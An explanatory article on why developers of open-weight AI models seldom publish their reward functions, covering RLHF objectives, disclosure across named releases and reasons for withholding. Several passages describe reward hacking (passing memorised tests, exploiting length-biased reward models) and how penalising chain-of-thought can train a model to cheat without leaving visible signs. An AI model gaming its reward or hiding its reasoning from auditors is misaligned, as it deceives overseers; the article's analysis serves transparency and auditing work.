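# Undisclosed reward functions in open-weight models

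## What a reward function is and what an open-weight release contains

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download. The parameters are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Training for current chat and reasoning models usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a procedure called the reward function scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward function can be a neural network, an ordinary program, a second language model that acts as a judge, or a weighted mix of these. Developers seldom publish it with the parameters, so people who audit the model or train it further usually can't inspect how its answers were scored.

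### From text prediction to a chat model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that this usually takes 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is the base model, which does little more than continue text. In Lambert's example, a base model given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" adds George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

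Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects prompts with good answers and continues next-token training on them, usually computing the loss only on the answer tokens so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. About a million prompts are enough, according to *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on post-training. At this stage the model learns by imitating the answers, and nothing scores its own outputs yet.

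Reinforcement learning needs a score, and for much of what people want from a chatbot, nobody can write a rule that computes one. But people can say which of two answers they prefer, so the developer shows pairs of answers to human annotators, or increasingly to another model, and records their choices as preference data. The developer then uses this data to train a reward model, typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number r. The reward model is trained so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1 point higher than B, A should win about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Lambert points out that only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

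In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the score directly by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against unit tests. This is called a verifiable reward, and it requires no reward model. According to Lambert, the field has been shifting computing resources towards this kind of training since about 2024, though it still uses preference training.

Some developers don't use a separate score. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that dominated open models in 2024, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. A model trained only this way has no reward function for its developer to withhold, so outsiders would instead ask for the pairs and the DPO settings.

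### The objective and the meaning of beta

The trained model, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability for each prompt, is called the policy and written π. Reinforcement learning starts from a copy of the model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning, and this starting point serves as the reference model, π_ref. The usual objective is to find the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

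J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt from the developer's collection and y is the policy's answer. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over prompts and answers. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts probability on answers that the reference model would rarely give. Training therefore maximizes the average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the starting model.

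The penalty exists because a model can learn too much from a reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the term over-optimisation for when training on the reward lowers performance elsewhere.

What β does is easiest to see from the solution. The policy that maximises J, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives it, gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

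Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better answer 2.7 times the probability of the other. With β = 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. The same reward function would produce models that behave very differently, so publishing it without β leaves out a good part of what shaped the model.

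The first work to apply the method to language models adjusted β automatically to keep the divergence near a target. Later recipes mostly fixed β at a small value (0.05 in the open-instruct training code), and many recipes for reasoning models dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 contain neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. With β at zero, the formula above no longer applies, and how far the model moves from its starting point depends on the algorithm and on when the developer stops training.

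### Why "the reward" is seldom one formula

In a current model, the symbol r usually stands for a collection of parts, though it suggests a single function. How those parts are combined matters a great deal, as a hypothetical example shows.

A prompt asks for a function that converts dates to a standard format. The reward has three terms: the share of ten unit tests that the code passes, a judge model's mark between 0 and 1 for clarity, and a penalty for the fraction by which the answer overruns 1,000 tokens. Their coefficients are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. One answer passes eight tests, gets 0.9 for clarity and runs to 1,400 tokens, which is 40% too long. Its reward is

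1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.05

A terse answer passes all ten tests, scores only 0.3 for clarity and stays within the length limit, so its reward is 1.15 and training favours it. Doubling the judge's coefficient from 0.5 to 1 raises the terse answer's reward to 1.30, but the readable answer now gets 1.50 despite failing two tests, so training favours the readable one instead. A developer could truthfully write "we reward correctness, clarity and brevity" in both cases.

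The test term can be computed in more than one way. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, describes experiments with two versions, one that equals the share of tests passed and one that equals 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Under the all-or-nothing version, the reward for the first answer in the example drops from 1.05 to 0.25.

Reward functions that use a language model as a judge have more parts. In *MatrixReward* (2026), a research paper on training for open-ended writing, one language model reads a prompt with four existing answers and writes three to five weighted grading criteria, and another acts as the judge. The experiment used 2,560 prompts. Computing the same score requires the judge, its instructions, the generated criteria and their weights. Coefficients can also change during training. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended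 Post-Training* (2026), the weight on the judge's overall mark falls linearly over roughly 800 training steps.

The prompts matter as much as the scoring because the objective averages over them. A reward for careful code has little effect on a model that sees few coding prompts. The difficulty of the prompts also matters. Many recipes build on an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. A prompt contributes nothing if all its answers score the same, as happens when the model always solves it or always fails. The *Olmo 3* recipe removes these groups of answers.

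Models also differ in how their training is divided into stages. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes about the simplest arrangement in current use. Rewards come only from programmatic checks, with no reward model, and two separate runs produce two models, one of which reasons before it answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's open-weight series, describes one of the more elaborate arrangements. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for different domains, each with its own prompts and reward signals. Rule-based checks and test cases scored the tasks that a program can verify. For other tasks, the model being trained also served as the judge, guided by written criteria, and reinforcement learning improved both its judging and its answers. Each of three reasoning modes had its own length penalty. DeepSeek then trained a single final model to match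 the output probabilities of more than ten of these specialists, with a weight for each.

In that last stage, the final DeepSeek-V4 model imitated models that had been trained on rewards, rather than training on a reward itself. Because the judge changed during training, an exact copy of the scoring would have to include the judge's parameters at every step. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a similar structure for its largest model. The team trained five experts by reinforcement learning in different domains, merged them by combining their parameters, and then did a final round of supervised fine-tuning. A sensible request for the reward behind either model would cover the set of scoring procedures and the recipe that combined their results.

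### What is in the download

A typical open-weight release contains the weights, a configuration file that gives the dimensions of the network, a tokenizer that converts text to tokens and back, a licence, and a model card, which is a short document on intended uses, test results and known limits. The tokenizer's settings normally include the chat template, the code that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the model. Larger developers often add a technical report. For example, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Chinese company released the weights, a technical report and parts of the infrastructure, such as fast attention code and tools for running agents at scale.

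None of this requires the reward, because a finished model does not use one. The reward model is a separate network, the unit tests and judge prompts are part of the training system, and the coefficients are settings from a finished training run. *K2-Horizon* observes that the data, intermediate states and decisions behind open-weight models are rarely released with them. The intermediate states include the reference model, whose absence matters to outsiders trying to infer the reward from the weights.

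The K2-Horizon release shows how much a developer can include in an open-weight release. It lists 380 checkpoints across six models, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs, and 17 code repositories, one of which contains the reinforcement learning software. For the later training stages, it provides programs that regenerate the data.

### Degrees of disclosure

Between silence and a release on that scale, disclosure of a reward comes in five degrees.

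1. No statement. The developer publishes the weights without saying how it scored answers.
2. Description in prose. A report names the kinds of reward ("test cases", "a judge with written criteria") but gives too little to compute a score.
3. Formula with coefficients. The report defines the terms and says how they combine, including any length limits and changes during training.
4. Runnable reward. Outsiders can execute the scoring, because the developer has published the code, any reward-model weights, the judge prompts and the mixing coefficients.
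5. The data and annotator instructions behind it. The developer also publishes the prompts, the preference data and the guidance that told annotators what to prefer.

Running a reward function takes more than its formula. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a paper on teaching models to write research plans, gives its full reward formula, which is the share of grading criteria that a plan satisfies, minus 1 if the plan breaks the format rules. But computing the reward also requires the criteria for each prompt, the grader's instructions and the grader itself, which is a frozen copy of the model from before training.

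These degrees of disclosure apply to the parts of a reward more than to a release as a whole. For example, a developer may publish runnable code tests but describe its judge in one sentence. A degree also does not always include the ones before it, since some developers release preference data without the reward model they trained on it.

### A behaviour specification is a different document

Developers sometimes publish a behaviour specification, which describes how they want the model to act, including whom it should obey, what it should refuse and how frank it should be. Readers can easily mistake this for a plain-language version of the reward, which is what the training system scored.

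The research-plan experiment illustrates the difference. Its designers wanted good plans, but scoring by criteria tends to reward longer answers, as *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* acknowledges, so they added a hard limit of 750 words. Under the resulting formula, a 751-word plan that meets every criterion scores 0, the same as a 750-word plan that meets none. Nobody would write that into a specification or guess it from the sentence "plans should be thorough but concise".

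A developer can make a specification part of the reward, for instance by pasting its clauses into the judge's prompt. How much the clauses count then depends on the coefficient, how the judge interprets them, and how many training prompts involve them. The published text of the specification doesn't include any of this information.

Neither the specification nor the reward function establishes what the model itself came to pursue. In the date example, a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns memorised outputs gets full marks on the test term while converting no other date correctly. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly without doing what the designers wanted. A model trained on that reward might have learned to write correct code, to pass tests, or some mixture that depends on whether it can see the tests. In every case, the specification would be "write correct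 code" and the reward function would be the same ten tests.

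## What released models disclose about their rewards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run since 2023, scores AI companies on how much they publish. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which range from training data to whistleblower policy. It scored each company on its flagship model as of May 2025. Five of those models had open weights: DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 4, IBM's Granite 3.3 and AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.6.

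The average score in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a project page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, fell from 58 to 41 in a year, partly because the test became harder, with 55 new indicators and only 9 left unchanged. But publishing weights didn't make a company open about the rest. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Open-weight developers did better than closed ones as a group, but much of their lead comes from IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66). DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30.

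### The indicator closest to the reward

None of the 100 indicators covers the reward function. The closest is "model objectives", which a company earns by giving "a clear description of the associated learning objectives" for every training stage it describes, or by explaining clearly how that stage changed the model. Wan and colleagues found that only about half of the companies disclosed their stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. That decline is better evidence that companies are disclosing less than the fall in the total score is, because the team left the indicators on training methods largely unchanged.

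A company can get the point without publishing anything about a reward. Under the scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, a company need only state the intent of a stage, such as making the model less harmful, or report test results from before and after it. In the accompanying sample answer, the whole entry for reinforcement learning from human feedback is that it aligns outputs with human preference judgments.

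The scorers gave DeepSeek the point for R1, though the passages they quote as evidence contain no reward term. The passages mention "reasoning-oriented RL" and a later round of reinforcement learning on prompts "from all scenarios". Alibaba also got the point. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* explains that the company "names all 5 stages by their objective", and counts three stages of pretraining and two of post-training. The post-training items are control over how long the model thinks and the transfer of skills from large models to small ones. Elsewhere the report lists two stages of reinforcement learning for Qwen3, one for reasoning and one for general behaviour, but neither appears in the evidence for the point.

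Meta got no point for stages or objectives (Stanford CRFM, *Meta Transparency Report*). It was one of seven companies that submitted their own reports to the index, while the index team compiled the reports for DeepSeek and Alibaba from public documents (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Meta also released no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford University, 2025). Its launch post did outline the order of post-training (light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO), so the zero slightly understates what Meta had made public. The post didn't describe what the reinforcement learning rewarded.

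A second indicator covers whether a company lists the capabilities it optimised in post-training. Wan and colleagues credited seven companies with such a list, including all three of these developers. Meta's list includes visual recognition, image reasoning and captioning. Such a list narrows down what the reward must have covered, but it does not show how the developer scored any of those capabilities.

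Only IBM earned the point for code. Earning it does not mean that IBM released its reward in runnable form, because the scoring rules accept training code that differs from the code a company used internally.

The companies scored much better on disclosing how they want their models to behave. They earned an average of 67% of the points for behaviour policy, with R1 and Llama 4 at 75% and Qwen3 at 50%. For data, computing power, methods and other training inputs, they averaged 9.2 out of 34 points, or 27%. Readers of these documents therefore tend to learn far more about the intended behaviour than about the rewards meant to produce it.

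### Reward terms in six technical reports from 2025

The index scores whole companies, and only a few of its points concern training, so the developers' own technical reports are a better source on rewards. Six reports from 2025 cover most of the ways developers of reasoning and agent models described their rewards at the time.

It matters in each case whether the reward covered the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Auditors often read this text for signs of cheating or bad intent. If a judge marks down reasoning that mentions cheating on a test, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. An auditor who finds no such signs therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model to leave them out.

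DeepSeek disclosed what it rewarded when training R1. In the first round of reinforcement learning, a rule checked whether the answer was correct, and a second term measured the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. The second term acts directly on the reasoning, and DeepSeek added it because earlier versions mixed Chinese and English. In the final round, which also covered general prompts, DeepSeek added two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The helpfulness model read only the final summary. The harmlessness model evaluated the whole response, "including both the reasoning process and the summary", according to a DeepSeek passage quoted by Stanford CRFM. Anyone checking R1's reasoning for harmful content is therefore reading text that DeepSeek trained to contain less of it.

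The version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 gives more detail. In it, DeepSeek writes the reward as a sum of its terms, gives β as 0.001, and reports that it trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs and the safety model on 106,000 labelled responses. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. It also reports that training R1 from its base model took roughly 80 hours on 512 processors. But DeepSeek released neither the two reward models nor any training code, so outsiders know the formula for R1's reward but can't compute it for chat answers.

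MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was just as direct about M1. The model's reward initially covered correctness and format on reasoning tasks, and the company gradually mixed in general tasks scored by a reward model. The reward model favoured long answers, and the policy exploited this by writing more. MiniMax had to detect the problem during training and recalibrate the reward model several times. This disclosure is rare in a release document and useful because outsiders can learn which fault to look for in the finished model. However, no single version of the reward model trained M1, and the report doesn't give the successive versions.

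Alibaba was much less specific about reasoning in Qwen3. For the general stage, it describes more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring, and three kinds of reward: rules, a language model that compares the answer with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. It also lists the stage's aims, including following instructions, keeping to formats, using tools, and being helpful and engaging. Alibaba doesn't state how it weighted the tasks or whether the preference model read the chain of thought. These omissions matter more than usual because other people often use Qwen3 as the starting point for their experiments.

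Zhipu AI trained three experts for GLM-4.5, in reasoning, general chat and agent tasks, and then distilled them into one model. DeepSeek later used a similar approach on a larger scale for V4. Zhipu discloses that the chat expert's rewards came from rules, human preferences and judgments by other models, with penalties for faults such as mixing languages and repeating text. For agent tasks, a badly formatted tool call ended the attempt with a reward of zero. The GLM-4.5 report does not make clear how much pressure each expert's training put on the chain of thought. Training could have shaped the agent expert's reasoning quite differently from the reasoning expert's, and the final model was distilled from both.

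Kimi K2, from Moonshot AI, writes little or no chain of thought, partly because Moonshot penalised answers that ran over a length budget. For open-ended tasks, the model compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria, many of which Moonshot printed in an appendix. One criterion forbids opening an answer with a compliment to the user. Another forbids sentences that explain why the answer is good, which only makes sense as a defence against a model that had learned to raise its score by praising its own answers. Moonshot also acknowledged that the criteria may favour confident answers even where the question is ambiguous, a fault that an auditor could test for immediately.

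NVIDIA's report on Llama Nemotron lists an accuracy term and a format term for the reasoning stage. In the later preference stage, NVIDIA used a publicly downloadable reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, with prompts from a dataset it had also published. Anyone can therefore run that term of the reward, which none of the other five developers made possible for their preference rewards. However, it is unclear whether the reward model saw the chain of thought, so two people running it on the same answer, one with the reasoning included and one without, could get different scores.

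Mistral AI published a short but complete reward formula the same year for Magistral, its first reasoning model. An answer in the wrong format scores 0, and a correctly formatted one scores 0.1. A correct result adds 0.9, replying in the user's language adds 0.1, and an answer that runs too long loses up to 0.1. Readers can work out from these figures that a correct result counts nine times as much as replying in the user's language, and that a short answer cannot make up for a wrong result. Mistral published the formula without releasing its training problems.

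Developers also shape behaviour when they choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, so looking only at the reward can mislead. For R1, DeepSeek discarded sampled reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For Qwen3, Alibaba discarded reasoning that showed signs of guesswork or contradicted the final answer. A model that imitates the remaining examples will write less of what the developer removed, even if no reward term covers it. So a developer could truthfully say that it never rewarded or penalised the chain of thought and still have selected heavily for how that text looks.

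### Model cards, hubs and game-playing policies

Most people who download a model see its model card and never open the technical report. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, offers a card template that many developers fill in. It has headings for topics such as training data, preprocessing, hyperparameters, evaluation and environmental impact, but none for the reward. The closest is "Model Architecture and Objective", under technical specifications, which a developer can fill in by naming only the type of network. The structured data at the top of a card, which Hugging Face uses for search and filters, can record the licence, the datasets and the base model, but has no standard entry for a reward model or reward function.

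Developers could disclose some of this information in the datasets entry. Those who trained on public preference data can link it there, so readers can see the comparisons that shaped the model. But the entry doesn't distinguish pretraining text from preference pairs, and developers who used private data leave it empty.

Policies for games and simulated robots often have a public reward function, even when the developer has uploaded only the policy. A typical one on Hugging Face plays a task such as landing a spacecraft in Gymnasium, an open library of test environments. The environment's code computes the reward at every step, so a reader can find and run the reward function if the model card names the environment and its version. The reward used in training may still differ, because developers often rescale it. The usual setup for Atari games reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1, so a policy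 trained that way received the same reward for hitting a high-scoring target as for a low-scoring one. Many of the shared policies for physical robots learned by imitating human demonstrations, so they have no reward to publish.

Hubs also host stand-alone reward models, but most of these were not used to train the well-known open-weight models. Research groups train many of them on public preference data, to compare methods or to give others a substitute for the unreleased ones. The R1 and Qwen3 releases include none of the reward models that their reports describe. However, NVIDIA released its reward model for Llama Nemotron, and in 2024 Alibaba released the one it had used to train Qwen2.5-Math.

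### Releases with a runnable reward

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, has disclosed the most, over a series of releases. Tülu 3, from late 2024, is a post-training recipe applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Ai2 published the fine-tuning data, the preference pairs, the prompts for reinforcement learning, the training code and the settings, so anyone with enough computing power can run the recipe. In the last stage, the reward is 10 if a program confirms the answer and 0 if not. The tasks are school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints, such as writing a given number of paragraphs.

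Ai2 did the same for Olmo 3 in 2025, this time also releasing its own base models and pretraining data. The post-training data, called Dolci, comes in separate sets for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can see which prompts were used in each stage. Outside researchers have already studied the Olmo family's preference data in ways a closed release would have prevented.

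Even these fully open releases can pass on the effects of an undisclosed reward, because Ai2 got most of the preferences from other models rather than from people. For Tülu 3, it had GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, rate competing answers. For Olmo 3, it paired answers from a stronger Qwen3 model with answers from a much weaker one and treated the stronger model's answer as the better. The pairs and the rule that produced them are public, but the strengths and quirks of the stronger model's answers trace back to Alibaba's reward for Qwen3, which isn't public.

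NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets contain the human judgments that Ai2's releases mostly lack. For the first dataset, released in 2023, annotators rated about 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2 followed in 2024 with about 21,000 answers, rated more carefully. HelpSteer3 followed in 2025 with about 40,000 comparisons, including some on code and some in languages other than English. NVIDIA described how the annotators worked and licensed the data for commercial use.

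Lambert wrote in 2026 that no open model comes with fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Models trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come close to being exceptions. Llama Nemotron used HelpSteer2, but NVIDIA started from chat models that Meta had already trained on its own unpublished human preference data. Nemotron-4 340B, an older model that NVIDIA built from its own base model in 2024, is a stronger candidate, because NVIDIA reported that HelpSteer2 was the only human-annotated data behind its reward model. Whether it counts depends on how strictly one reads "preference data", since the annotations were mostly ratings on a scale rather than choices between answers. Lambert's statement clearly holds for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

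### Releases by degree of disclosure

The table below uses the five degrees of disclosure from the previous section: (1) no statement, (2) prose, (3) a formula with coefficients, (4) a runnable reward, and (5) the data and instructions behind it. The last column gives the highest degree that any substantial part of the reward reaches.

| Release | What the developer published about the reward | What is missing | Highest degree |
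|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (2025) | Order of the post-training stages; capabilities it optimised | All reward terms | 1 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Three kinds of reward; more than 20 tasks in the general stage | Weights of the tasks; whether the preference model read the reasoning | 2 |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | Sources of reward for each expert; penalised faults | Weights; reward models; treatment of the reasoning | 2 |
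| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | Correctness and format terms; a reward model with a known length bias | The successive versions of the reward model | 2 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Programmatic checks; a length budget; text of many judging criteria | The judge's state during training; weights of the criteria | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Rule-based checks; the model as its own judge; a length penalty for each reasoning mode | The judge's parameters at each step | 2 |
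| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Sum of named terms; β; size of the preference data | Both reward models; training code | 3 |
| Magistral (2025) | All terms with their values | Training problems | 3 |
| Llama Nemotron (2025) | Accuracy and format terms; a public reward model and public prompts for the preference stage | Whether the reward model read the reasoning | 5 |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | Reinforcement learning software; training logs; programs that regenerate the data | Nothing of comparable size | 4 |
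| Tülu 3 (2024) | Code, coefficients, prompts and preference pairs | The closed model that rated the answers | 5 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Code, prompts and preference pairs | The rewards behind the models that wrote the paired answers | 5 |

Most of the degree 2 entries come from companies that compete with the largest closed laboratories, while the entries at the bottom come mainly from a non-profit, a university and a chip maker. Moving from degree 2 to degree 3 takes little effort, and Alibaba or Zhipu could have closed much of that gap by publishing a page of coefficients. Moving from 3 to 4 takes much more, because the developer has to release reward models and judge prompts.

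The degree also doesn't measure how useful a disclosure is. Kimi K2 has a degree of 2, but an auditor can learn more about likely faults in chat answers from its printed criteria than from Magistral's complete formula, because Magistral's reward covered mathematics and code. One sentence from the developer can be more useful than a repository for answering a narrow question, such as whether training touched the chain of thought.

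### Reading a missing statement

Alibaba has not disclosed whether its preference model was given Qwen3's chain of thought. If the company scored only final answers, the reasoning took whatever form helped to produce them, but if it scored the whole text, the reasoning partly reflects what the reward model scored highly. Nothing in the Qwen3 report favours either possibility. Other developers' choices are a poor guide, because DeepSeek did both within a single training run.

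*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited 41 model entries from 17 families. It applied 24 of the index's indicators to pretraining, leaving out reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training, and treated a zero as insufficient disclosure, never as evidence that the developer hadn't done something. Gaps in reward disclosure can be read the same way. If a report doesn't mention a length penalty, the developer may not have used one, or may have thought it too minor to mention.

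A second reason for caution is that documentation doesn't reliably improve from one release to the next. In Islam and Zaman's 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases, the later one scored lower in 11 and higher in only 6. DeepSeek's entries scored 6 out of 24 for three releases, then fell to 5, 4 and 3. These scores cover pretraining, so disclosure of rewards may not have followed the same course, but they do show the risk of using an old report to fill a gap in a new one. Islam and Zaman counted earlier documentation only if the developer explicitly stated that it still applied. By that standard, DeepSeek's account of how it judged harmlessness in R1 is no evidence about V4 unless DeepSeek says it kept the method.

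The audit also suggests that the point for "objectives" is easy to get when there is little to explain. In pretraining, where the objective is normally to predict the next token, 37 of the 41 entries got it. Only the 14 entries that Islam and Zaman classed as open-source or reproducible had published their training code. The other 27 had only open weights.

Explicit statements about a reward can also be wrong. DeepSeek writes that its helpfulness model read only the summary, and outsiders have only the company's word for this. DeepSeek had no obvious reason to lie, but a bug or a late change to the pipeline could have made the statement false without anyone noticing. Published code reduces this risk only if it is the code that ran. A release like K2-Horizon, which includes checkpoints and logs from the training runs, allows the strongest check available. An outsider can generate answers from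 a saved checkpoint, score them with the published reward, and compare the average score with the one the developer logged at that step.

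## Why developers leave the reward out: reasons, incentives and legal duties

Developers often credit reward models with much of a chatbot's performance. Yet they publish very little about how they train or evaluate them, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) pointed out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. One of the clearer explanations from a developer is for a closed model, GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report (2023) cites competition and safety as reasons for omitting the model's training method, size and data. For open-weight models, many of the explanations come from outsiders and are guesses about developers' motives, though often plausible ones.

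### Competitive value

A company that releases a model's weights lets competitors copy that model, but gives them much less help with building the next one. Releasing the reward would help them do that. The reward reflects what the company learned from failed runs, such as those in which MiniMax found its reward model favouring long answers. It often also reflects expert judgments that the company paid for. The computation can be cheap by comparison. DeepSeek trained R1 from its base model in a few days, so a rival with a similar base model and the same reward could have repeated the work at modest cost.

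*On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, a LessWrong post from soon after ChatGPT's launch, infers that competition is the main practical obstacle to releasing the reward, but it quotes no company saying so. The post argues that companies are mistaken, because an open project could produce a better reward than any of them could build alone. Ordinary annotators can't judge a new proof or a medical diagnosis, and ChatGPT miscounted syllables in haiku at the time, perhaps because few poets had checked its answers. An open project could attract experts in these fields. The leading companies would also keep their lead, because few others can afford to train the largest models.

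This reply has only partly held up. Volunteers did build open preference data, including the OpenAssistant project in 2023, which had more than 13,000 contributors. But leading developers still pay for expert judgments and keep them private. The post also assumed that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, which would make the reward less valuable to a rival. Verifiable rewards have weakened that assumption. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised an experimental version of R1 from 15.6% to over 70% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A reward with that effect is worth much more to a competitor than one that mainly adjusts tone.

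A better reply is that a reward function's competitive value fades. DeepSeek published R1's reward formula eight months after it released the weights. Other developers could also publish a reward once they have a newer model to sell.

### The work of packaging a reward

The reward for a coding agent usually depends on several pieces of software, which makes it harder to publish than a single file. To score one attempt, the training system may have to start a sandbox (an isolated environment where the model's code can run safely), install a specific version of a software project, run its tests, and send the results to a judge model on another cluster. Some of these parts may belong to other companies. If the judge is a commercial model, its owner can change or withdraw it, and the published reward stops working. A judge that changes during training, as DeepSeek-V4's did, is even harder to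 publish.

This reason is mostly an inference from how training systems work, but companies have said something similar about transparency in general. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to take part in their 2025 index. One that declined said its team was too busy to prepare a report. Another said this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the index's three highest scorers all sell to businesses. NVIDIA also declined, yet it has published more about its preference reward than most developers, so declining to take part is weak evidence of secrecy about rewards.

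Publishing a reward function takes substantial work only if the developer releases complete, runnable code. A judge model's instructions are plain text, and the coefficients are already in a configuration file. Mistral's whole reward formula for Magistral fits in a paragraph. The Allen Institute for AI and the K2 Team have released working code on far smaller budgets than the largest companies have.

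A developer could also keep the reward model on its own servers and let researchers send it text to score. *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a 2023 article in the Interconnects newsletter, argues that giving researchers access would also give companies new ways to test their models' robustness. A hosted service avoids most of the work of packaging the model for release, but it would last only as long as the developer kept paying for it.

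### Licences, lawsuits and annotators

Rewards often contain other people's material. The mathematics problems may come from a textbook, the unit tests from a repository with a restrictive licence, and the comparisons from a supplier whose contract forbids redistribution. Publishing this material makes infringement much easier to prove, because anyone can search an open dataset for their own work. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, an ETH Zurich review of how openness affects the security of language models, and link the legal uncertainty to a decline in open training data. Wan and colleagues also infer that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, and mention one that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

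Zingg and colleagues report that NVIDIA held back some of the training data for its Nemotron 3 models because it lacked a licence to redistribute the data.

Preference data also raise privacy problems. The prompts may come from real users who typed in names or medical details, and an annotator's choices can reveal political or religious views. Releasing the reward model without its data reduces the risk but may not remove it. Attackers can use membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. According to research reviewed by Zingg and colleagues, this generally works poorly against large general models and better against fine-tuned ones. Reward models are fine-tuned, so the attack is more likely to work on them.

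These are good reasons to withhold data but not the formula, since a coefficient of 0.5 contains no copyrighted text or personal details. Zingg and colleagues suggest that open weights and an open training pipeline with closed data may suit some uses, and they list Spain's ALIA models as an example. However, their definition of data includes preference pairs and reinforcement learning environments, so even this compromise could leave much of a reward unpublished. For new data, a developer can ask annotators for permission at the start and choose prompts that it is free to share. NVIDIA has published human judgments under a commercial licence in its HelpSteer datasets.

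### Leaked test items

A developer that publishes its mathematics problems and hidden unit tests may make them useless for later training. Copies spread across the web and end up in the data for the next pretraining run. A model that has memorised an answer gets full reward without solving the problem, so the problem no longer trains the intended skill. Reliable problems are expensive to write and check, and publishing them would also compromise any private tests the developer draws from the same pool.

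This reason follows from how verifiable rewards work, and it supports withholding the problems rather than the whole reward. The program that checks an answer may be a few lines of code that compare two numbers. The developer could publish that program with a sample of the problems, then release the rest when it no longer needs them.

A developer that hides its training problems to protect future tests also makes its current test scores harder to trust. Outsiders can't tell whether the problems include questions from public benchmarks, which they could search for if the training data were open. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

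### Gaming and attacks

Knowing a reward could help people exploit it. A commenter on *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models* compares the problem to search engine optimisation, where website owners write for the ranking algorithm rather than the reader. People who know what a reward model scores highly could word dishonest text to match, hoping language models will repeat it. The commenter also expects others to over-optimise a released reward model. The author agrees this is a fair objection if less competent organisations would train worse models this way.

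*Can Open Be Too Open?* offers more evidence that openness helps attackers, though none of it comes from an attack on a published reward. Zingg and colleagues review research in which access to a model's guardrails made some attacks more successful, and people who knew how a developer filtered its training data could plant harmful examples that passed the filter. An attacker might use a published harmlessness reward in a similar way, by searching for harmful answers that the reward scores as harmless and then looking for prompts that make the model produce them.

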